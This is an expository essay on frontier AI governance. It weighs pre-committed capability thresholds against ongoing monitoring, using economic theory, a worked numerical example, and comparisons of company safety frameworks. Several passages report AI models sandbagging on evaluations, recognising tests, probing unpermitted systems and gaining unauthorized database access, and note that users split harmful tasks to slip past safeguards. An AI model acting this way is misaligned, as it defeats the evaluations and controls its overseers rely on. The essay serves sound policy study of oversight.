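# Pre-committed Change Plans versus Ongoing Monitoring in Frontier AI Governance

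## What the two approaches are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which people use for tasks from drafting letters to writing software. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model that qualified in 2023 would not qualify now. Developers and governments worry about a few severe harms from these models, chiefly help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it.

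A developer or regulator can guard against such harms in two broad ways. They can make an advance commitment, which is a rule, set before they know the facts, for what the developer will do if a stated condition is met. Or they can rely on ongoing monitoring, which means observing a model and its effects, in training or in use, and choosing a response based on what they find.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to how it will respond to a model's test results before it has them. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI promises not to release a model at that level until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, such as blocking harmful requests or protecting the model from theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*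 (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, excerpts the framework alongside other developers' policies.

Under ongoing monitoring, a developer's software might scan conversations for signs of misuse and flag an account whose owner has been splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Staff then read the exchanges and decide whether to close the account, tighten a filter, or do nothing because the user is a security researcher. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that companies frequently disable accounts they find being used for crime. It also notes that some misuse is hard to detect, and splitting up a task is one way around the safeguards.

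Few people propose using only one approach. The UK government's 2023 list of good practice for developers included setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each threshold, and monitoring models continually. The debate is mostly about how much weight to give each approach and what to do when they conflict.

### Two questions inside "ex ante" and "ex post"

Writers on regulation often call advance commitments *ex ante* ("from before") measures and monitoring an *ex post* ("from after") measure. Sometimes they mean before or after someone decides on the response, and sometimes before or after the harm. Mixing up the two meanings causes confusion. A critic who says that ex post governance comes too late for AI is probably thinking of lawsuits after a disaster, but a team that watches a model closely may catch a problem before anyone gets hurt. Timing also gets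 less attention than it deserves. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals but leaves out "when to govern" because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which measures should come.

Keeping the two questions apart gives four combinations.

| | The response takes effect before harm | The response takes effect once harm has begun |
|---|---|---|
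| People settle the response in advance | Capability threshold; predetermined change plan | Automatic shutdown on an alert |
| People choose the response when they see the facts | Restricting a model after tests or monitoring reveal a danger | Liability after harm |

A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level, is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards. A predetermined change plan is a document, approved in advance, that lists which changes a maker may make to a product without new approval and how the maker must test each one. Medical device regulators use these plans for software that will keep changing after it goes on sale. Although the two belong to the same category, a threshold restricts the developer when a condition is met, while a change plan lets the developer proceed as long as the change stays within agreed limits.

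An automatic shutdown cuts off a model when a monitoring system raises an alert. Engineers choose both the alert and the response beforehand, but something has usually started to go wrong by the time the alert sounds. How much has gone wrong depends on what triggers the alert. If the trigger is an early sign, such as an AI agent probing a computer system it has no permission to enter, the shutdown may come before any damage, in which case it belongs in the left-hand column.

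A shutdown button that a person must decide to press is different again, because nobody has settled in advance when to press it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms. A mechanism alone does not commit anyone to using it. The article also reports a French safety group's complaint that the text lacks teeth. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, describes the "kill switch" duty in California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as among the most controversial parts of the bill. Newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave that duty out.

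Unlike a threshold, liability is settled only after someone has suffered a loss, when a court decides who owes what to whom. The rule that a careless company must pay for the damage it does exists beforehand, and the prospect of paying can make a company careful. Whether this will work for AI is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues point out that harms are hard to trace to a specific design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, and the users.

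In the remaining box, at the lower left, someone sees a danger coming and improvises, as the US government did in 2026 when it acted on what it had just learned. Anthropic's model Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human guidance, and in April the company released it only on a restricted basis. A successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, reached the public in June. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that within days the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5's suspension on national security grounds. CSIS describes the directive as blocking access to both models for people who were not US citizens, and adds that the voluntary frameworks of the time were not designed to anticipate such a model.

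The rows of the table separate advance commitments from ongoing monitoring by when people decide what to do. Under either approach, people can act before or after harm has happened.

### Why AI models strain both

Writing a good rule in advance requires naming the dangerous condition and knowing how to test for it, and neither is easy with AI models. Models learn patterns from enormous amounts of data, and the mathematical goal developers set for training, such as predicting the next word, captures only part of what they want from the finished product. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in a new model, and often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. A list of thresholds can therefore omit the ability that turns out to be dangerous. The UK government said in 2023 that developers were unlikely to find a set of tests that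 would reliably detect every identified risk. It suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a model would trigger a response well before it became dangerous.

The tests also have weaknesses. Models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed during evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. In at least some of these cases, the developer's uncertainty triggered the response.

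This partly supports monitoring models in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same as the originals on standard benchmarks. Some harms seem to appear only when people use a model. But monitoring depends on access. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. They cannot recall the model after that, and users can run it where the developer cannot observe it.

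Models, or the systems around them, also change after release. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Customers can also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) or connect it to new tools. The safety tests done at launch then no longer cover exactly what people are using. The UK government advised developers to consider a fresh risk assessment after fine-tuning or other substantial changes, including when a model gains tools. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open which changes count as substantial, and a developer that ships updates constantly has an incentive to interpret the word narrowly. Monitoring has difficulties too, because a single model may support applications in healthcare,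 finance and education. One fault can therefore appear in many places at once, and fixing it disrupts everyone who depends on the model.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before the public has heard of it. A rule that applies only at public launch doesn't cover this period. The UK government warned in 2023 that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if the system leaked, was stolen, or caused damage during internal use. The gap may be wide, since leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Some advance commitments do apply before launch. At OpenAI's "Critical" level, the one above "High", safeguards must be in place during development whatever the release plans. Even so, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, was still advising OpenAI in July 2026 to evaluate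 the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. Monitoring is also limited before launch, because there are no customers or outside researchers to notice anything odd, only the company's own staff.

### From company policies to laws

In 2023, METR introduced the idea of a safety framework, a policy in which a developer publishes its thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the frameworks have changed, still gives the number as twelve in September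 2026. Some prominent developers have not published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the French company Mistral among the Seoul signatories without one, and the Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published one either. Over the same period, governments began to write the voluntary practice into law. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and added a code of practice in 2025 that calls for signatories to maintain a framework. California's S.B. 53, in effect since 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois approved another in 2026.

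A company can have a framework without having made a firm commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions 1.0 to 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, including a February 2026 rewrite that critics read as a retreat from the company's promise to pause.

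### The evidence dilemma

Governments choosing between deciding early and waiting to see face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage.

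Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to the state of the science, with its unreliable tests and unexplained outputs, and to developers knowing things outsiders don't, such as what data went into a model and what problems came up during development. Outsiders can't easily find out for themselves, because building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Competition and slow institutions make matters worse, even when the evidence exists. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and major legislation takes years to pass while the best models improve from month to month.

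Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Many legislators decided which models a law should cover by the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure and once tracked ability reasonably well. Developers then learned to get more out of a model by using more computation when it answers, so a model can now be more capable than its training computation suggests.

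The drawback of waiting for evidence has also become easier to see. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, described risks that had once been hypothetical as serious and documented. This evidence became available only after models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

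Advance commitments are meant to let a government avoid choosing between acting now and waiting. The "if-then" form common in safety frameworks lets people agree on a response now and take on most of the burden only if the condition is met. This helps, but someone still has to write the condition using today's evidence, and may pick the wrong one. Monitoring is a form of waiting that produces evidence along the way. This is useful provided the warning comes before the harm and reaches someone able to act on it.

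California's lawmakers have tried to address the shortage of evidence directly with S.B. 53. Under the law, as Ziosi explains, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain powers to check their claims. Legislators can then write later rules with more evidence. This approach is reasonable if serious harms arrive gradually, but if the first one is very large, the evidence will have come too late to be of much use, and even a crude rule agreed beforehand would have been worth its drawbacks.

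## When it pays to commit in advance and when to wait and watch

In the 1970s and 1980s, economists began to work out the conditions under which a crude rule is worth its drawbacks. They were writing about accidents, inflation and the development of wild land, so their results need some adjusting to fit AI. Much of the theory compares safety regulation, which tells a company beforehand how careful it must be, with liability, which courts decide after harm has occurred. A court acts later than a monitoring team can, but both can use facts that nobody had when the rules were written.

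### Safety rules and lawsuits

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better if companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Regulation looks better when a company could do more harm than it could ever pay for, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Liability often costs less to run, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check companies that may never harm anyone. Shavell concluded that societies roughly follow this logic, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

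The mathematics is in a companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident, which would do harm *h*. Society is best off when the company chooses the *x* that minimises

x + p(x) × h

But a company facing liability minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

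where *q* is the probability that someone sues and *y* is what the company owns. The last term means whichever of *h* and *y* is smaller, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Take a developer with assets of $10 billion that could do $100 billion of damage and expects a lawsuit half the time. It will take as much care as if the damage were only $5 billion.

A regulator can't observe each company's *h*, so it sets one standard for all of them, at the level that suits a company posing the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Shavell found that it is often best to combine regulation with liability, and that the standard can then be laxer than it would be by itself, because the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. If *q* or *y* is low enough, that fear is too weak to push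 any company beyond the standard, and regulation alone does just as well.

For the gravest harms from frontier AI, a developer's ability to pay and its likelihood of being sued both look low. A large developer might be able to compensate the victims of a data leak, but not those of a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI harms are hard to trace, which suggests that many victims would not know whom to sue. Both factors lead the theory to favour advance rules for catastrophes. Running costs matter less than usual, since only a handful of companies build these models and a regulator could inspect them all.

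Knowledge is the harder factor. Developers know more about their models than governments do, which would normally be a reason to leave decisions to them. But Shavell's basic model assumes that each company knows its own *h* exactly, and AI developers don't. An extension of the model comes closer by splitting the harm into two parts, one that the company knows and the regulator doesn't, and one, common to all companies, that only the regulator knows. For example, a developer might know how much its model helps with a cyberattack, while an intelligence agency knows who is planning one. If developers underestimate the part of the harm that the agency knows about, they will take too little care even when they expect to pay for all the harm they cause. A regulator can correct this with a stricter standard or, if the information isn't secret, by sharing it with developers.

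Shavell's case for using both tools disappears if companies can always pay and victims always sue. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason that survives even then. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if a court decides that it was less careful than it should have been, and it has to guess beforehand where the court will draw the line. In the 1987 working paper version, the company minimises

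C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

where *C* is the cost of its precautions, *A* is the expected cost of accidents, and *R* is the probability that a court would find its precautions inadequate. Extra care saves the company money in two ways, by reducing accidents and by making it less likely to take the blame for those that still happen. A company with a fairly good idea of where the line is will tend to overshoot, because a little extra care makes it much safer in court. A company with very little idea will tend to do too little. More care hardly changes its chances in court, and it expects to escape paying some of the time anyway.

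A minimum safety standard makes companies take more care, which helps if they would otherwise have taken too little and makes matters worse if they were already taking too much. Kolstad and colleagues gave car accidents as an example of a well-understood risk, and genetic engineering as one where nobody could be sure what a court would expect. Frontier AI seems much closer to genetic engineering. Developers have little case law showing how much testing is enough, and a minimum standard does the most good under that kind of uncertainty. In a comment on their paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) treated the result as a conjecture and added a premise to complete it.

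The result also depends on companies believing that a court might demand more than the minimum standard, as Kolstad and colleagues assumed. On that assumption, the best minimum is lower than the level of care society wants, because uncertainty about the court leads companies to exceed the minimum. If a legislature told AI developers that following their own safety frameworks would protect them from lawsuits, they would no longer have that reason to do more, and a low minimum would result in a low level of care.

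### How often the same case comes up

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by the cost of making and applying them. In his terms, lawmakers give a rule its content before people act ("do not exceed 55 miles an hour"), while a court gives a standard its content afterwards ("do not drive at an unreasonable speed"). Either way, someone has to work out what speed is safe. Lawmakers do this once, at the start, if they write a rule, but under a standard drivers have to guess and courts have to work it out in each case.

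The choice therefore depends a good deal on how often the situation recurs. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 2 to apply, while judging a case from scratch under a standard costs 12. The rule saves 10 per case, so it recovers its writing cost after ten cases, but if the situation arises only twice, the standard is cheaper.

In AI, advance rules suit routine events. Developers update their models constantly and handle huge numbers of suspicious requests, many of them much alike, so it makes sense to decide beforehand how to test an ordinary update or when to suspend an account. A new kind of dangerous ability is rare, and each case may look different from the last, which favours judging it when it appears. Capability thresholds can still be worth setting in advance, because the relevant frequency is how often people consult a rule, and developers can consult a threshold every time they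 test a model, even if very few models cross it. Knowing the rule beforehand also gives them time to build the safeguards.

Kaplow separated when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule written in advance can be complicated, and a court can apply a vague standard very simply. The distinction helps in reading safety frameworks, which often mix rules set in advance with standards whose content is decided later. OpenAI's promise to act is a rule, since the company fixes the "High" level before testing a model. How much it must do is left to a standard, because it promises safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk, and someone at the company has to decide what is sufficient once the model exists.

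Two features of frontier AI make the cost comparison less reliable. First, a speed limit can last for decades, but an AI threshold may need rewriting within a year or two, as happened when training computation stopped being a good guide to a model's ability. Each rewrite incurs the drafting cost of 100 again, perhaps before the rule has produced savings in ten cases. Second, a court can clarify a standard only by ruling on something that has already happened, which is tolerable when the early cases are small but a poor way to learn about harms too severe to allow even once.

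### Promises that stop being worth keeping

All this assumes that people keep a rule once they have made it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why even a well-meaning government may not. They imagined a flood plain where it would be best for everyone if nobody built houses, but where any houses that did go up would be worth protecting with dams and levees. People expect that protection, so they build houses, and the government builds the dams and levees. That decision is reasonable once the houses are there, but the outcome is worse than if the government had been able to bind itself not to build them.

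Time inconsistency arises when a promise that was best to make is no longer best to keep once it falls due. In the formal two-period version, people act in the first period partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do in the second. Once the second period arrives, those actions are in the past, and a government that does what is best from then on ignores the effect its policy had on them. Kydland and Prescott showed that this is harmless only if expectations don't affect people's early actions, or if those actions don't affect the final outcome.

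Their main application was inflation. They assumed that unemployment follows

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

where *x* is inflation, *xᵉ* is the inflation people expected, *u\** is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below its natural rate only by producing more inflation than people expected. Each year it has a reason to try. But people know this and expect the higher inflation, so prices rise faster and unemployment stays where it was. A government that could not use its discretion would have the same unemployment and stable prices.

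The argument holds even if the government is well informed and far-sighted, so better tests of AI models would not remove the problem. A binding rule can also be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from rules that set different responses for different circumstances. A capability threshold is a flexible rule, since what the developer must do depends on the test result.

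Committing in advance can help when people act on what they expect a regulator to do later. Once hospitals and banks have built their systems around a model, withdrawing it becomes so disruptive that a regulator will probably require only a patch. Customers who expect this have little reason to keep a second supplier. If they believed that the regulator would withdraw a dangerous model, more of them would prepare for it, and the withdrawal would do less damage. Incident reports raise a similar problem. A regulator may promise not to punish companies that report their own near misses, but once it has a report, it no longer needs the promise to get the information. Companies that foresee the temptation to break the promise won't report their near misses.

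Developers face this problem too. A promise to pause at some level of danger brings most of its benefits early, since it can reassure legislators, attract cautious employees and perhaps persuade rivals to promise the same. When the model reaches that level, the company already has those benefits, and only the drawbacks of pausing remain. Critics saw something like this in Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

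The theory fits less well in other respects. Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agrees on a fixed goal, and in their inflation model people also forecast policy correctly on average. In AI, people disagree about the goal and keep discovering new facts. A developer that drops a threshold may be breaking a promise, or it may have learned that the threshold was a mistake, and outsiders often can't tell which. The argument also applies only where outcomes depend on people's expectations. Whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen doesn't depend on what anyone expects a regulator to do, so nothing is lost by waiting for the test result, as long as the consequences of that result are set in advance.

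### What waiting is worth

When an action could do irreversible harm, holding off has extra value because people can use what they learn later. Economists call this quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable the wilderness will prove. If people leave the land alone this year, they can still build next year, but once they build, they can't get the wilderness back. Leaving it alone therefore has quasi-option value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

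A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces a similar choice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and that publishing would bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. The expected gain from publishing now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so publishing now looks better than never publishing. But suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the model is safe, and would reduce the gain from publishing a safe model from 10 to 7. The developer would then publish only if the model turned out to be safe, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so waiting is better than publishing now.

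People who oppose early regulation also talk about the value of waiting, but they mean waiting to make a rule, not waiting to release a model. Legislators can repeal a bad rule, though often slowly, but nobody can recall published weights, so the argument tends to favour holding back a dangerous model, which in practice may require a rule made in advance. The argument is weaker if holding back also does permanent damage, for example if a careful company loses its lead to a reckless one or patients die while a useful system sits unused. Then both choices close off options, and the decision has to rest on estimates of the losses from each.

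How people learn also matters. Arrow and Fisher compared full development with none, and in their model people learn even while the land is undeveloped. But some faults in AI models show up only in use, so a developer learns less from a model that nobody uses. A limited release on the developer's own servers is often a good compromise, because the developer can watch what happens and still withdraw the model. However, being able to withdraw it helps only against harms that build up slowly enough for someone to step in.

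### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that 5% of new AI models are dangerous, and a developer can test each model against a capability threshold before release. The test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. Each stop counts as a loss of 10 units, whether or not the model was dangerous. A dangerous model that gets through immediately does a one-off, irreversible harm, *I*. It then does 20 units of harm a month for 12 months, or for one month if the developer is monitoring it. Monitoring counts as a loss of 1 unit.

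Out of every 100 models, five are dangerous, and the test stops four of them and lets one through. It also stops 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. That makes 13.5 stops, so the expected loss from stopping is 0.135 × 10 = 1.35 per model.

With the threshold alone, that one model does *I* + 12 × 20 = *I* + 240 of harm, so the expected loss is 1.35 + 0.01 × (*I* + 240), or 3.75 + 0.01*I*. With monitoring alone, all five dangerous models get out, but each does only *I* + 20 of harm, so the expected loss is 1 + 0.05 × (*I* + 20), or 2 + 0.05*I*. With both, the expected loss is 1.35 + 1 + 0.01 × (*I* + 20), or 2.55 + 0.01*I*.

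| Approach | Expected loss per model | If I = 0 | If I = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 + 0.05 × I | 12.0 | 37.0 |
| Threshold only | 3.75 + 0.01 × I | 3.75 | 8.75 |
| Monitoring only | 2 + 0.05 × I | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| Both | 2.55 + 0.01 × I | 2.55 | 7.55 |
| Both, trigger honoured half the time | 2.275 + 0.03 × I | 2.3 | 17.3 |

If there is no irreversible harm, monitoring alone is cheapest. The test would prevent some damage, but monitoring already limits the damage, and the false alarms cost more than the test saves. Irreversible harm reverses this, because monitoring can do nothing about it. Using both is better than monitoring alone when

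2.55 + 0.01 × I < 2 + 0.05 × I

that is, when 0.04*I* is more than 0.55, or *I* is more than 13.75. This is a low bar. It is less than the harm that a dangerous model does in a single month. Adding monitoring to the threshold is worthwhile whatever the size of *I*, because it costs 1 and saves 0.01 × 220 = 2.2 by cutting eleven months of harm from the models that slip past the test.

If the developer honours the trigger only half the time, it releases half of the models it ought to stop. The loss from stops falls from 1.35 to 0.675, but the developer now stops only two of the five dangerous models in every 100 and releases the other three. The total loss is 1 + 0.675 + 0.03 × (*I* + 20). With *I* at 500, this is about 17.3, more than twice the loss when the developer always honours the trigger and almost twice the loss from a reliably honoured threshold with no monitoring. It is still well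 below the 27.0 from monitoring alone, so an unreliable promise has some value, roughly in proportion to how often the developer keeps it.

That proportion assumes that the developer breaks its promise at random. If the developer chooses when to break it, then with these numbers its discretion can raise the loss much more than it can lower it. At *I* = 500, a developer with perfect judgment, which ignored the trigger for every false alarm and obeyed it for every dangerous model, would have a loss 0.95 lower than if it always obeyed. A developer that did the opposite, perhaps because the most capable models are also the most profitable, would have a loss of 27.95, which is 20.4 higher than if it always obeyed and slightly worse than having no threshold at all.

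A developer may ignore the trigger because it bears the whole cost of stopping but may pay for only a small part of the harm from release. Only about 30% of the models that the test flags are dangerous (4 out of 13.5). With monitoring and *I* at 500, releasing a flagged model does expected harm of about 154 (4/13.5 × 520), while stopping it costs 10, so stopping is better for society. But releasing the model is cheaper for the developer if it expects to pay for less than about 6.5% of the harm. This is closer to Shavell's problem of weak liability than to the problem Kydland and Prescott describe, because in this example stopping is still best for society after the alarm. The remedy is either to make the developer pay for more of the harm or to give the decision to someone who doesn't bear the cost of stopping, as banking law does when it requires supervisors to act on a bank that is short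 of capital.

Two of the example's many simplifications are especially important. It treats the 5% share of dangerous models as known, but nobody has a reliable figure. If only 1% of models were dangerous, adding the test to monitoring would be worthwhile only if *I* exceeded about 114. The example also assumes that monitoring always works within a month. The detection lag, which is the time between the start of a harmful event and its discovery by someone able to act, could easily be longer. If it were more than about seven weeks, using both the test and monitoring would beat monitoring alone even with no irreversible harm.

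The 80% detection rate is probably the most doubtful number, because models can sometimes recognise a test and underperform on it. If the test caught only 40% of dangerous models, the loss from using both at *I* = 500 would be 17.75, about the same as when a developer ignores its trigger half the time. The example also assumes that models the test misses are no harder to monitor than others. If models that hide an ability during testing also hide it in use, adding monitoring will help less than it does in the table.

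The example also leaves out other companies. If a rival released a similar model during a stop, the stop might cost far more than 10 and would prevent less harm. At a cost of 100 per stop, *I* would have to be above 317.5 for the test to be worth adding, and higher still if the rival's model did the same damage anyway. Finally, the example covers a single release, so the formulas leave out benefits to later ones. A developer that monitors its models can use what it learns to improve its next test, and if it keeps a costly promise, people may believe its next one.

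## How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold involves a series of decisions, and the developer's own staff make nearly all of them. They choose a threat, describe the ability that would make it serious, pick tests, and set an alert level below the threshold as a safety margin. Then they judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, apply safeguards if it has, and decide whether to release the model, delay it or stop developing it.

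OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind handle these steps differently. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company was rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

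### Naming the danger

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing the harm. The harm must be one that people could not cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. This last condition fits the economics of irreversible harm, since it reserves thresholds for cases where acting afterwards would be too late. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, approves the analysis of how each harm could happen.

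OpenAI's criteria exclude threats that nobody yet knows how to measure. Under these criteria, OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It dropped persuasion in 2025, while Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Its table has no separate entry for cyberattacks, even though its model Mythos stood out for finding software flaws.

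The next step is to describe the dangerous ability. All three companies have a threshold for help with biological weapons, but they word it in surprisingly different ways.

| Developer | Wording of the threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release outside the company |
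| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Protections at least as strong as the company's existing ASL-3 measures |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "Provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", leading to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A recommended level of security, and internal approval of a written safety case before release outside the company |

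CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and "uplift" means help beyond what people could get without the model. OpenAI measures that help against the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline for this threshold, though for novel weapons it uses the best models of 2023. Google DeepMind's "expected harm" also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold by helping novices, yet stay below Google DeepMind's if very few people were likely to attempt an attack.

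None of the three puts a number on "meaningful", "significantly" or "severe scale". Anthropic has tried to be more exact about automated research. One way a model can cross that threshold is if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Gains multiply, so if a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold one. In July 2026 the company decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same because something else is slowing it down. Its wording had left that case open, and it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

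### Tests and early alerts

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds" for them beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. If its advisers want more evidence, they can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to elicit the capability. The testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might obtain both. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

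Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance too. In October 2024 it began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold instead. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or set off needless alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In Kaplow's terms, this replaced a rule with a standard. A fixed test can become outdated, but a developer that chooses its evidence after seeing the model can more easily choose evidence that supports release.

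An early alert gives the developer time to prepare. The margin between the alert and the threshold has to cover how much models may improve before the next full assessment, and how much more outsiders may get out of a model than the testers did. If ability rose steadily along a single scale, the alert level would be

alert = threshold − (monthly improvement × months between assessments) − extra ability outsiders may find

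Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, models gain 3 points a month, the developer runs full assessments every six months, and outsiders with better tools might add 5 points. The alert score should then be 80 − 18 − 5 = 57. If progress doubled to 6 points a month, the developer would have to lower the alert score to 39 or assess its models every three months. Real abilities do not rise this smoothly, so any alert score calculated this way is a guess.

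Google DeepMind follows this logic most closely. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment, and the company may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of "tracked" levels, which cover significant but not severe harm. Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer but replaced it in 2024 with informal estimates of how fast its models would improve, because the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

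A developer can also respond to an alert by raising the threshold that triggers it. Google DeepMind allows its staff to do this if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That may be the right response if the threshold was too low, but a company that raised it after every alert would gradually use up its safety margin.

### Below the threshold, above it, or unclear

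One convincing demonstration can be enough to show that a model is above a threshold, but no set of tests can prove that it is below. Testers would have to rule out every combination of prompts and tools that anyone could use to get the model to do the dangerous thing.

A model that fails a task 100 times in a row may still be able to do it. If its true success rate were 1% and each attempt were independent, the chance of 100 straight failures would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, yet someone who tried 500 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. After 100 failures, testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3% with the prompts and tools they used. The evidence is weaker still if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Where OpenAI suspects this, it says it will find a test that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on the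 model's ability.

Developers could often avoid this difficulty with earlier models, because a model that gets basic questions about viruses wrong is unlikely to guide anyone through making one. This argument fails once models start answering correctly. In a post explaining its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) described reaching that point in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either, because a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to guide a novice through delicate laboratory work.

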